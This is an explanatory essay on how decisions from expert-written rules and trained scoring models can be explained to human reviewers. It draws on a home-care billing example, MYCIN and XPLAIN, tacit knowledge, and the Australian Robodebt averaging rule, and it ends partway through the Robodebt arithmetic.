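# Written rationales for rules and explanations of black-box models: when a decision can be explained to a human reviewer

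## What does it mean to explain a decision to a reviewer?

Insurers, banks, tax offices and welfare agencies use software to help decide which claims to pay at once, which to look at again and which loans to refuse. Some of this software applies rules that experts in the field wrote, and some runs a model, learned from past cases, that gives each new case a number. Often a person reviews the output before the decision is made and must be able to explain that decision. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) defines explaining as communicating information that lets an audience reach a justified understanding of the thing explained. Whether an explanation is adequate therefore depends on who wants it and what for.

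Suppose a home-care company bills an insurer for 19 hours of work by one carer on one day. The insurer checks its claims with two systems. The first is a set of rules, one of which flags the claim and displays the text "more than 16 hours by one carer in a day is rarely possible; check for pooled billing or a typing error". Pooled billing means that the provider has billed several carers' hours under one carer's name. The second system is a trained model, which gives the same claim a fraud score of 0.87 and no text.

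### Rules, models, scores and flags

A rule is an if-then statement that people wrote and that fires when its conditions hold for a case. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, give the usual form, in which ∧ means "and":

if condition₁ ∧ condition₂ ∧ condition₃ then outcome

The home-care rule flags a claim if the hours billed for one carer on one day exceed 16. The software can keep a record, called a trace, of which rules fired, in what order and on which facts. Here the trace contains one rule, which fired on the figure 19. The text about pooled billing is a rationale, which someone who knew home care wrote to explain why the rule holds. The software would flag the same claims without it.

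Developers train a model on past cases instead of writing its conditions themselves. They collect, say, several hundred thousand claims, each labeled with whether investigators found fraud. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the labels. The trained model computes a score for a new claim from details such as the hours, the type of service and the provider's history. If the developers have calibrated the score as a probability, about 87 of every 100 claims that score 0.87 will carry the fraud label. The score therefore describes how common the label is in a group of claims, not whether a particular claim is fraudulent. Park and Brociner (2026), in *Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles for Fraud, Waste, and Abuse Review*, warn that confirmed fraud labels in health care are rare, arrive late and depend on the authorities' enforcement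 resources.

Training can also produce if-then statements. A decision tree is a model that works through a branching series of tests, and Guidotti and colleagues explain that each path from the top to an end point reads as an if-then statement. That statement may look just like the home-care rule, but it came from the data, and no expert had a reason in mind when it was produced.

The organisation picks a score threshold, say 0.80, and flags every claim above it for a person to review. A flag signals that someone should examine the case. Park and Brociner, who work for a company that builds such systems, insist that it is not yet a decision, because claims can show that a provider's billing changed but seldom why. The same increase may come from deliberate overbilling, a new line of service or the replacement of one billing code by another. They also describe a real measure similar to the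 16-hour rule. Fang and Gong converted the procedure codes that doctors bill to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, into hours of work, and found about 2,300 physicians billing for more than 100 hours a week. This does not establish fraud, but it compares the bills with a real-world limit that an investigator can test.

The reviewer is the person who examines the flagged case and answers for the decision, such as an auditor, caseworker, claims examiner or loan officer. "Auditor" here means someone who examines cases, although in writing about AI an "audit" often means a test of the model itself for errors or bias. Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu (2022) use "auditor" in the first sense in *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection*. Their system picks out hospitals with suspicious Medicare billing and attaches explanations, so that auditors can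 see where to investigate further.

### Why a model may be opaque

The insurer's staff can't simply open the model and read off why it gave the claim 0.87. Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three obstacles to doing this, and *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) adapted and extended her scheme.

The obstacle may be secrecy, if a vendor wants to protect an investment or fears that people who know the criteria will game them. Selbst and Barocas point out that such secrecy has little to do with machine learning. An insurer could also hide the 16-hour rule, because a dishonest provider who knew the threshold would bill 15.5 hours.

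The reader may instead lack the necessary skill. A claims examiner who cannot program gains nothing from the source code, even if the vendor shares it. This problem is also old, and the insurer can bring in someone with the training.

Complexity is different because it remains even when the model is fully disclosed to a skilled reader. Selbst and Barocas call it inscrutability, meaning that the relationships inside the model are too numerous, intricate and interdependent for anyone to follow. They connect it with four mathematical properties.

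- A model is linear in the hours billed if each extra hour changes the score by the same amount.
- It is monotonic if extra hours always push the score in the same direction.
- It is continuous if a tiny change in the hours never makes the score jump.
- Its dimensionality is the number of variables it takes in.

A person can work through a linear model with three variables on paper. Remove linearity, monotonicity and continuity, raise the number of variables to several hundred, and nobody can say what the score would have been at 12 hours without running the model again. (The home-care rule jumps too, at 16, but with only one variable the jump is easy to keep in mind.)

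The standard here is whether a person can simulate the model mentally, which Selbst and Barocas concede is a thin notion of understanding. Someone might predict every output correctly and still not know why the model behaves as it does. A black-box model may be closed because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complex to follow. It is worth finding out which, because a court order can end secrecy but can't make the model less complex.

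### What "why?" can mean

Even if an expert with enough time could read the whole model, the question "why?" would still be ambiguous. A reviewer who asks why the home-care claim was sent for review may want to know what the system computed, why that result is evidence of the alleged fraud, or why refusing the claim would be right under the norm that applies, which here is the contract between insurer and provider and any law behind it.

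Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) draws part of this distinction. Some why-questions take a fact for granted and ask what accounts for it, such as why the planets move in ellipses. Others ask for grounds to believe a statement that may be false, such as a forecast that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic. "Why did the model output 0.87?" is a question of the first kind, since nobody doubts that it did, while "Why think that this claim is fraudulent?" is of the second. Hempel also held that an adequate explanation of a fact supplies potential grounds for believing that fact, which can mislead a reviewer who loses track of which fact is being explained. A full account of the model's arithmetic gives excellent grounds for believing that the model output 0.87, but it does not by itself show that the claim is fraudulent. For that, the reviewer needs to know how often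 claims with such scores prove fraudulent, or what connects the inputs with fraud.

Researchers in machine learning have drawn a similar distinction. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019), Biran and McKeown called the answer to "how did the system arrive at the prediction?" an explanation, and the answer to "why should we believe the prediction is correct?" a justification. Other writers use "justification" only for the grounds that make a decision right, which is the more useful sense when a person must answer for a refusal. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that work on explainable AI rarely defines the word.

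The three questions have different answers for the home-care claim. The rule's trace shows that the system found 19 to be more than 16. The rationale gives a reason to find this suspicious, but the expert who wrote it chose "rarely" rather than "never" and named a typing error as one of two things to check. Neither settles whether the insurer should refuse to pay. The contract may let a provider bill two carers' hours under the name of the one in charge. In that case, the reviewer would find pooled billing, as the rationale suggested, and the right decision would be to pay.

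The model's computation is fully available as arithmetic, but there is too much of it to follow. Post-hoc methods give a shorter account of an output after the model has produced it. Suppose such a method accurately attributes much of the 0.87 to the hours and much to the provider's postcode. The reviewer then knows roughly what the system computed, but not why a postcode should be evidence of fraud. Perhaps a criminal ring worked in that district, or perhaps investigators spent a year there and so found more fraud than elsewhere. Even if the link is real and strong, it may be unfair or unlawful to hold an address against a provider.

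Selbst and Barocas retell a well-known medical example of the gap between computation and evidence. Rich Caruana and colleagues examined a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were in danger, and found that it associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The pattern in the hospital data was real, because patients with asthma watched their breathing, came in earlier and received faster and more intensive treatment, so more of them survived. Anyone could see what the model computed, and some medical knowledge was enough to recognize it as a terrible reason to treat an asthmatic patient as safe. If the model had relied on skin cancer instead, Selbst and Barocas argue, a doctor would have had no ready explanation for or against the relationship. They call such relationships nonintuitive. Making the model transparent does not help with them, because the reader already sees the relationship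 but cannot tell what to make of it.

A system can also fail to meet the norm even when people understand how it works. Guidotti and colleagues describe a program that screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London in the 1970s and 1980s. It used no field for ethnicity, but it drew on surnames and places of birth, and it lowered the chances of women and ethnic minorities. An accurate description of that computation would have explained each rejection without justifying it.

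A reviewer, too, can make the right decision without being able to defend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes the considerations that favour an act from those the person acted on. In its example, a finance minister introduces a sugar tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but she didn't act for that reason. Similarly, a claims examiner might refuse the home-care claim because 0.87 looks high, without opening the timesheets. If the timesheets show invented hours, there was a good reason to refuse the claim, but the examiner didn't act on it.

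*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation, meaning the main factors that led to a decision, as part of the decision's justification. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend less on seeing an algorithm's inner workings than on understanding why its decision is correct. For the home-care claim, how much of the computation anyone must explain to justify the decision seems to depend on how the reviewer uses the score. If the score only flagged the claim for review, and the refusal rests on the timesheets, the examiner can defend the refusal without knowing how the score was computed. (The provider may still object that the insurer singled it out, but that is a complaint about the flag.) If the refusal rests on the 0.87 itself, the computation is one of the grounds for refusal, and the examiner must be able to defend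 it like any other.

### Who is asking

Lazar notes that a layperson may not understand an explanation that satisfies an expert. The people who ask about the home-care claim also need different explanations because they want to do different things with the answer.

To check a decision, the reviewer needs to know where to look. With the text on the rule, the reviewer can start by asking for the rota and comparing the bill with the original timesheet. A score of 0.87 alone shows how concerned to be, but not where to start. Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, make the general point that a prediction is of limited use to a decision-maker who cannot justify trusting it. Park and Brociner first tried forecasting each provider's billing and reviewing those with large misses. The size of the miss did not show an analyst whether the cause was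 growth, a switch between services, a change of codes or something worrying, so they turned to describing what had changed. The explanation also has to suit the time available. Guidotti and colleagues observe that a person deciding on a loan has time for a long and thorough explanation, while a person facing an imminent disaster needs a simple one.

The affected person, here the home-care provider, wants to contest the decision. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, says that the subject of an automated decision needs to know how it came about in order to challenge or appeal it. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, add that people need to see the rationale as well as the system to contest a decision. The provider can answer "19 hours under one carer's name" by sending in a rota with two names on it, but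 has nothing to rebut if told only "0.87".

What the law requires the insurer to disclose is a separate matter. An affected person may want an explanation for reasons other than contesting the decision. Some want to know how to get a different result next time. Selbst and Barocas see value in this but also a drawback, since advice on how to avoid a flag takes the rule as given and shifts the burden to the person flagged. Others want an explanation as a matter of respect. The psychologist Tom Tyler, whom Selbst and Barocas cite, found that people may accept a proceeding as fair even when they lose, if they are treated properly. The interests of the two sides can also conflict, and Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that whoever gives the explanation can choose one that discourages a challenge, for instance by naming a more acceptable factor instead of the one that affected the decision.

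A court or supervisor that wants to hold the reviewer and the insurer to account usually needs to look at more than one case. *The Case Against Explainability* describes courts that require public agencies to give reasons, and quotes the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's point that whoever gives a reason usually appeals to a rule or principle broader than the decision itself. If an insurer refuses the claim because one carer can hardly work 19 hours in a day, the same reason applies to every other claim for a 19-hour day. A supervisor can pull last month's claims and check whether the examiners treated them alike. If the decision rests on the score instead, the supervisor can check whether everyone applied the 0.80 threshold evenly, but it is harder to establish why the model weighs hours and postcodes as it does. For that, Selbst and Barocas would have the supervisor consult the records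 of how people built the model, including the options they considered and rejected.

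## What does the text attached to a rule explain, and what does a rule leave out?

Someone wrote the text about pooled billing that accompanies the home-care rule. MYCIN, a program that Stanford University researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating infections, had no such texts for its rules. Its developers expected that displaying the rules in readable English would explain the advice well enough.

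*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the project by its members, says that Edward Shortliffe first added a command that showed the current rule in program code, to help find errors. The group then saw that an English version would be useful to doctors too. Randall Davis later turned the command into two, WHY and HOW, which let a doctor follow the reasoning up towards the program's main goal or down towards the facts. The history also mentions a concern that reviewers will recognize, which is that doctors are responsible for what they do on a program's advice and so have to understand the basis for it.

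### Asking MYCIN why

MYCIN works backwards from a goal. To identify the organism causing an infection, it collects the rules that conclude something about the organism and tests their conditions one by one. If a condition is unresolved, the program looks for other rules that could settle it or prompts the doctor for the answer.

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, uses rule 543, the steroids rule, as an example. In slightly simplified form it reads:

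if the infection is meningitis ∧ only circumstantial evidence is available ∧ the infection is bacterial ∧ the patient is receiving corticosteroids then *E. coli*, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* may be the cause

"Circumstantial" evidence comes from the patient's situation, not from a laboratory's direct observation of the organism. The rule also gives each organism a certainty factor (0.4 for *E. coli* and 0.2 for *Klebsiella*), a number that measures how strongly the conditions support that conclusion.

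In Clancey's sample consultation, MYCIN's question 23 is whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY three times.

1. The program prints that the answer will help to determine whether Smith is immunosuppressed. It shows rule 343: if the patient is not a compromised host, then the patient is definitely not immunosuppressed.
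2. The doctor's next WHY asks what immunosuppression matters for. The program prints that it is trying to find out whether Smith has received corticosteroids, and shows rule 395: if the patient is not immunosuppressed, then the patient has definitely not received them.
3. The last WHY leads to the steroids rule. The program prints its goal, which is to determine the organisms causing the infection. It lists the three conditions that it has already established, the one about steroids that is still open, and the organisms that would follow.

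The doctor then answers no. MYCIN concludes by rule 343 that Smith is not immunosuppressed and by rule 395 that Smith has not received steroids, so the steroids rule fails on its fourth condition. After the consultation, the doctor can ask how MYCIN concluded that Smith had not received steroids. The program prints that it used rule 395 and that question 23 was the last question before this conclusion. If the doctor asks about question 23, the program prints that it was trying to apply rule 343.

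In this exchange, MYCIN inferred whether Smith was taking steroids from the answer to a broader question, presumably to save time, instead of asking the doctor directly. The trace shows this, so a doctor who knows that Smith does take steroids can see at once which rule caused the error. But the trace does not show why the person who wrote rule 395 thought the inference was safe enough to call definite.

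*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how MYCIN produces its answers. Every rule combines a few elements from a library of 60, and each element has an English template with blanks for the program to fill in. During the consultation, the program also builds a trace in the form of a tree of goals, which records whether each rule it tried succeeded and, if not, why it failed. A doctor can therefore ask why something did not happen. In one example, the doctor asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. The program prints that only rule 33 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and that rule 33 requires a spherical organism. The rule failed because this organism was rod-shaped.

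Such answers are faithful to the computation, because the program generates them from the same rules that it runs. If someone edits a rule, its English version changes with it. But the answers explain a limited amount, because the program always treats WHY as a request to find the rule that needs this piece of information and show what that rule would conclude. Clancey reports that Davis, who developed the facility, had already pointed out that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer a "why?" meant in any other way. Scott and colleagues wrote that their method of printing the rules is enough if the rules adequately show why the program acted as it did.

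The order of MYCIN's questions often has no medical meaning. The program tries rules in numerical order, so it may ask about alcoholism, which rule 535 covers, before it asks about steroids. A doctor might wrongly infer that alcoholism is the likelier problem. The order of conditions within a rule is different, because the rule's author often had a reason for it. The alcoholism rule requires the patient to be over 17 before it mentions drinking. Clancey explains that this seemingly medical condition encodes a social assumption that people who are not yet adults are not alcoholics. The author included it to spare doctors a pointless question about small children, but it also prevents the rule from ever firing for a 16-year-old who drinks heavily. A reader can't tell from the rule whether that exclusion was made for medical reasons or for convenience.

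### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey came up against these gaps when he tried to use MYCIN's rules for teaching. He was building GUIDON, a program that would take medical students through the rules, and found that it had nothing to offer a student who asked why a rule was true. His best-known example is a rule about the antibiotic tetracycline:

if the patient is less than 8 years old then do not prescribe tetracycline

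Tetracycline binds in growing bone, a process called chelation, and permanently discolours the teeth. Doctors avoid giving it to young children because people do not want blackened teeth. MYCIN's rule includes none of this explanation, and the program could apply the rule perfectly well without it. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in April 1975 about why so simple a rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

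The reason is useful because it shows when to break the rule. Clancey imagines a child with an infection that might be fatal. Tetracycline will not kill the child and the infection might, so a doctor who knows that the rule protects only the teeth may decide to prescribe the drug anyway. A doctor who has seen only the prohibition can't weigh it against anything. (In his recollection of 1993, Clancey gives the age limit as 7 instead of 8. The rule alone offers no way of settling which is right, whereas the mention of growing bones and permanent teeth at least tells a doctor which facts to look up.)

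Clancey's study of MYCIN's rules found four kinds of justification.

| Kind | What connects the condition with the conclusion | Example from MYCIN |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Properties that mark out a class | A gram-negative, rod-shaped organism that grows without oxygen may be *Bacteroides* |
| Cause | A process that leads from one thing to another | Tetracycline discolours a young child's teeth |
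| World fact | Common knowledge about people and society | A male patient is not pregnant |
| Definition, which Clancey calls "domain fact" | The meaning of a term in the field | An oral drug that the gut absorbs poorly does not count as an adequate dose |

Clancey thought it enough to name the property, fact or definition behind identification, world-fact and definition rules. Causal rules need more, partly because the causal knowledge behind them varies in quality. He adopted Szolovits and Pauker's distinction between a mere correlation, a complication (people know the direction of causation but not the conditions under which it occurs), and a well-understood mechanism. Most of MYCIN's causal rules were about complications. Their certainty factors are also hard to interpret. A factor of 0.4 for *E. coli* reflects both how strong the association is and how important it is to consider *E.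 coli* when choosing a treatment. A reader can't separate the two, and so can't tell a likely cause from a less likely one that would be dangerous to miss.

The home-care rule rests mostly on a fact about the world that everyone knows, namely that people have to sleep. It also rests on a causal claim, that pooled billing or a typing error can produce a bill for 19 hours that no single carer worked. A rule for refusing hours outside the contract would rest on a definition, and its rationale would only need to cite the clause.

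Besides sorting the justifications, Clancey separated three things that someone who fully understands a rule would know.

- Support is the justification itself. Steroids weaken the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body.
- Structure is the way the field arranges its concepts. Taking steroids is one of several things that compromise a patient's defences, and *E. coli* is one of the unusual causes of bacterial meningitis.
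- Strategy is the plan for using the rule. Once the doctor knows that the meningitis is bacterial, it makes sense to ask whether anything about this patient widens the range of possible causes.

The short text on the home-care rule covers support ("rarely possible") and a little strategy ("check for pooled billing or a typing error"). An examiner with forty claims to get through probably needs the strategy most.

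Whoever writes a rule must judge how much support to write down, because every step in a causal account can be broken into smaller ones. A full account of the tetracycline rule would soon include the chemistry of how the drug binds. Clancey observes that most readers are content to hear that tetracycline discolours teeth, because they already know that doctors withhold drugs that have unwelcome effects on the body. He concludes that an explanation satisfies people when it connects the rule to a pattern they know, which often means giving a more general idea instead of finer detail.

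He tested this with a program that restated the data in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection: an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule that links alcoholism with the bacterium *Diplococcus*, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. The reader still has to know that *Diplococcus* commonly lives in the mouth and throat, and that it can travel in the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain. Doctors would know this, but a hospital administrator might not, so the right amount of detail depends on who will read the text.

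### When the expert cannot say why

The reasons missing from a rule can be hard to get from the experts who use it. Clancey reports that the doctors he worked with very often could not explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct. When they did offer reasons, they did so slowly and tentatively enough that he doubted they ever consciously went through them in practice. He gives no counts, and the observation comes from a single project, but the people who made it had spent years getting rules from specialists.

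Clancey thinks experts do not need to go through the reasons behind a rule. The reasoning from a patient's young age to the decision to avoid tetracycline is the same every time, so a doctor who has learned the rule can skip it. He also suggests that experts' rules may rest on causal models that are incomplete or that the experts never learned.

A rationale that an expert writes on request may be a reconstruction rather than a report of how the expert came to hold the rule, which affects how far a reviewer can rely on it. It may even be false when the rule is good. Medical students had long learned that a low glucose level in the fluid around the brain and spine points to bacterial meningitis, because "bacteria eat glucose". Clancey notes that biological research has discredited this explanation, but the sign remains useful and the phrase still helps students remember it. A reviewer who checked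 only whether the rationale sounded plausible would have accepted it, while finding the error in the biology might have led a reviewer to reject a sound rule.

Some rationales are less vulnerable than this. If an expert in home care writes that one person can rarely work more than 16 hours in a day, others can test that claim, however the expert came to believe it. For a reviewer, whether the text gives grounds that someone else can check matters more than whether it accurately describes how the expert arrived at the rule.

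### Canned text and XPLAIN

The simplest way to supply the missing reasons is to store a text with each rule and display it on request. Wallis and Shortliffe (1982), in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, included such texts in an experimental program. They had noticed that MYCIN recommended the antibiotic carbenicillin together with a second drug for a serious infection without mentioning that the two drugs work better in combination. In their program, developers could attach a brief summary of the underlying mechanism to a rule instead of breaking it down into smaller steps. Developers also rated the complexity of each rule and concept, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. If a rule was too complex for the user, the program displayed the text along with it.

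Programmers call a prepared text of this kind canned text. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, names three weaknesses. People can change the program and the text independently, so it is hard to guarantee that they agree. Whoever writes the texts has to anticipate every question. The program also can't interpret the texts, so it can't compare explanations or give the same one in more or less detail.

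The home-care rule could suffer from the mismatch if the insurer lowered the threshold to 14 hours after a run of overbilling and the technician who changed the number left the text alone. A claim for 15 hours would then bring up the message that more than 16 hours is rarely possible. The examiner might think the software had made a mistake, or might not notice and repeat the message to the provider. MYCIN's translated rules could not have this mismatch, but they contained no reasons.

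William Swartout wanted explanations that gave reasons and still matched the program. He had worked on a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is slightly too high. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and junior doctors run it and ask questions aloud. Some asked about its methods and some were unsure what its questions meant, but others wanted a justification, such as why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The program could not answer requests for justification. When a user asked why it needed the patient's calcium level, it printed that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium. Swartout compares this to a recipe. A cook can bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder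 is for, and the recipe's writer had no need to explain it.

Swartout's solution, which *XPLAIN* (1983) describes in full, was to have the computer write the advisory program itself and record how it did so. People supply XPLAIN with a domain model, which holds facts about causes and effects, and domain principles, which are general instructions for what to do about them. An automatic programmer then breaks the overall goal, giving digitalis, into smaller and smaller steps until it reaches operations a computer can carry out.

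The check on potassium shows how this works. According to the domain model, too much digitalis and low potassium in the blood both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. This may result in ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance of the heartbeat. One domain principle applies to drugs in general. If a finding in the patient can cause the same danger as the drug, the program should check for that finding and reduce the dose if it is present. The automatic programmer searches the model for such findings and identifies low potassium, so it writes a step that asks for the potassium level and reduces the dose if the level is low. It also stores the facts and the principle that led to the step.

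When a doctor asks why the program needs the potassium level, XPLAIN translates this record into English. It prints that it is anticipating digitalis poisoning, that low potassium and digitalis both make the heart prone to the same disturbance, and that it will therefore reduce the dose if potassium is low. The answer gives the medical grounds, and it stays consistent with the program as long as both come from the same derivation. If researchers revise the domain model, they rerun the automatic programmer to produce a new program and a new record.

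Writing out the grounds also exposed a mistake. The old program treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as increasing patients' sensitivity to digitalis. When Swartout tried to derive that step, myxedema did not meet the principle's conditions for combining it with the other factors. He found in the medical literature that myxedema slows the removal of the drug through the kidneys, so the program should have handled it in a different part of the calculation. The mistake had not stopped the old code from running, and a canned text could have repeated it.

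XPLAIN's record shows only that a step follows from the domain model, so if the model contains a false claim about the heart, the program will use that claim to justify its advice. The method also leaves most numbers unexplained, because XPLAIN asks the developer for any constant a calculation needs. In one of Swartout's examples, the program multiplies the dose by 0.8 when calcium is high. A doctor can learn why it reduces the dose, but not why it does so by a fifth. An insurer that rebuilt its home-care rule this way would have the same problem. The system could use facts about sleep and billing to derive that very long days are suspicious, but someone would still have to supply the threshold of 16.

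Recording the reasoning behind rules also takes a lot of work. Swartout rebuilt major portions of the digitalis program, but not all of it. He argued that representing the knowledge is the hard part, and that getting the computer to write the program afterwards adds little difficulty. Neches, Swartout and Moore extended the approach in *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems* and gave a second reason for the effort, which is that systems are difficult to maintain, as well as to explain, when nobody has recorded their design reasoning. Clancey had already met this problem when he reorganized MYCIN's rules for a successor program. He needed many hours with the people who had written the rules to work out what the rules and their conditions were for.

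An organisation probably won't pay for a full derivation of a few hundred rules about insurance claims. Storing a text with each rule is cheap, and ordinary office discipline can reduce the main weakness of such texts.

### A rationale for the home-care rule

In the 1970s, Clancey and his colleagues thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993, ten years after his study of MYCIN, he preferred the term "design rationale". He now saw the text as a way to help people later understand why someone wrote the rule and improve it, not as proof that the rule is right. He argued that people can find any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change, so no single text can settle whether it is correct. A good rationale should also mention what was wrong with the previous version when people used it.

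This seems right, but a written rationale can still help an examiner defend a decision. An examiner who refuses a claim can't justify the refusal by pointing out that the rule has a rationale, because a carefully explained rule may still turn out wrong in use. The examiner can, however, cite the grounds given in the rationale after checking that they apply to the claim. The rationale has to contain enough detail for the examiner to check this.

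Clancey's 1993 paper lists questions that he would want students to ask about a classification of diseases. They include where it came from, who knows it, what it glosses over, how people settle disagreements about it and how to keep it up to date. An insurer could put much the same questions to the person who wrote the home-care rule. With invented details, the answers might look like this:

| Part | Entry for the home-care rule |
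|---|---|
| Ground | Carers need time to sleep, eat and travel, so one person can rarely give more than 16 hours of care in a day. A bill for more may reflect pooled billing, a typing error or hours that nobody worked. |
| Source | Two former home-care managers chose 16 because it leaves eight hours for rest. Nobody has compared this limit with past claims. |
| Known exceptions | Live-in care; cover for a colleague who fails to arrive; a night shift that the provider enters under a single date; contracts that let a provider bill a team under the lead carer's name. |
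| Author and date | Head of home-care claims, 3 March 2025. Replaces a limit of 12 hours, which flagged too many ordinary double shifts. |

The original text on the rule gave only a shortened reason and two things to check, without the source of the number. An examiner who knows the source can judge how far to rely on the number. Here it comes from the judgement of people who know the work, which is a good enough reason to look at a bill for 19 hours but a poor reason to treat 16.5 hours as worse than 15.5. Knowing the source also helps a supervisor see what to do next, since the insurer could go through last year's claims and see how many of the long days were genuine.

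The exceptions help the examiner judge when to set the rule aside, as the fact about teeth helps the doctor. If the provider sends in a contract for live-in care, the examiner can clear the flag and give a reason. If the insurer's database already shows that a claim is for live-in care, the exception would be better written into the rule as a condition, so that the rule does not fire and the trace shows why. The text is for exceptions that depend on documents or circumstances the software has no record of, such as a colleague who failed to turn up.

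If the text includes its author's name or post, people know whom to ask, which would have saved Clancey some of those hours. The date is the best protection against a text that no longer fits its rule. The software can generate the current conditions from the rule itself, as MYCIN did, and display them beside the rationale, with the date each was last changed. If the threshold was changed to 14 in June, but the rationale dates from March and gives reasons for 16, the examiner can see that the rationale belongs to an earlier rule.

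## When does a rule fail to give a good reason?

An out-of-date text is easy to correct once somebody notices it. Rules can fail reviewers in other ways, and these failures weaken the common claim that people can explain rules but not models. The home-care rule appears to support that claim because it has only one condition.

### Three hundred rules

Suppose the insurer has 300 rules. One clears long days in live-in care. Another, written by the travel-costs team, records a contract as live-in whenever carer and client share an address, so that the insurer doesn't pay for journeys nobody makes. Each rule has a sensible rationale, but together they let a dishonest provider avoid the check on long days by registering its carers at its clients' addresses, which neither author intended and neither rationale mentions.

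Someone checking for such effects two rules at a time would have to examine 44,850 pairs, and some effects need three or more rules. For a single claim, the reviewer can still read the trace, which lists the few rules that fired. But nobody can describe what the whole set does, such as which kinds of claim it never flags. A set of rules can therefore become inscrutable, in Selbst and Barocas's sense, even when people wrote it one sensible rule at a time.

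Large rule sets also change quickly. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, describe XCON, a program that Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out which parts a customer's computer needed. It had grown to about 6,200 rules, and roughly half changed every year. At that rate, about half the rationales also need review every year.

A rationale can go out of date even if nobody changes its rule. If the insurer starts to sell cover for live-in care, 19-hour days become ordinary, but the software still shows the same threshold and text. Comparing dates won't reveal this, so someone has to check from time to time whether the grounds for the rule still hold.

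For some thresholds, nobody recorded a reason. If the person who set a limit at 16 has left the company, the examiner can tell the provider that the claim exceeded the limit, but not why the limit is 16. It would be more honest to record that the insurer had to set a limit somewhere, and that 15 or 17 would have worked as well, than to make up a reason.

### Knowing more than one can tell

A deeper objection is that much expert judgement can't be written as rules. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. For example, people can recognize a face among thousands without being able to say how. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he gave the example of a cyclist, who stays upright by steering into each fall along a curve that depends on the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows the formula for this curve, and learning it would not teach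 anyone to ride. On this view, an examiner may correctly sense that a timesheet is wrong, but any rule she writes down will capture only part of what she noticed.

The sociologist Harry Collins replied in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that Polanyi's idea covers several different things. Some knowledge stays unspoken only because nobody has asked for it, or because the expert doesn't realize that others lack it. The cyclist has trouble using the formula because of the limits of human bodies and brains, but a machine could follow it. Collins thought the real difficulty lay in knowledge people pick up by living in a society, such as how to ride in traffic, where they have to judge what others will do. A claims examiner probably has some of each kind. Patient questioning, like Clancey's with the people who wrote MYCIN, can recover what the examiner has simply never been asked for or never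 thought to mention.

Lewis Goldberg replied with statistics in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Clinical psychologists had judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple weighted sum to each psychologist's own judgements, and these formulas generally matched the patients' actual diagnoses better than the psychologists did. So a formula can capture much of an expert's judgement without the expert putting it into words. But the formula is a set of weights, which gives a reviewer no more of a rationale than the expert did.

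An examiner with a hunch can justify a refusal if she finds evidence that others can check, such as two carers' signatures in the same handwriting. Until she does, the hunch, like an automated flag, is only a reason to investigate.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme with which the Australian government tried to recover overpaid benefits between July 2015 and November 2019. The rule behind it was short and had none of these difficulties, but it was wrong.

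The Federal Court of Australia describes the Robodebt system in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the resulting fortnightly figure with what the person had reported. If the averaged income was higher, the person had to explain the discrepancy. Anyone who failed to explain it owed a debt.

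Take someone who earns 13,000 dollars in 13 fortnights of work, loses the job, and then earns nothing for 13 fortnights on benefit.

| | 13 fortnights of work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $1,000 | $0 |
| Income after averaging over 26 fortnights | $500 | $500 |
| Error | $500 too low | $500 too high |

The errors cancel out over the year, but entitlement depends on income in each fortnight, and this person claimed benefit only in the second half. Averaging adds 500 dollars of income that they did not earn to every fortnight on benefit. Suppose for simplicity that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above the first 100. The system would then calculate an overpayment of 200 dollars a fortnight, or 2,600 dollars in total, for someone who had reported everything correctly.

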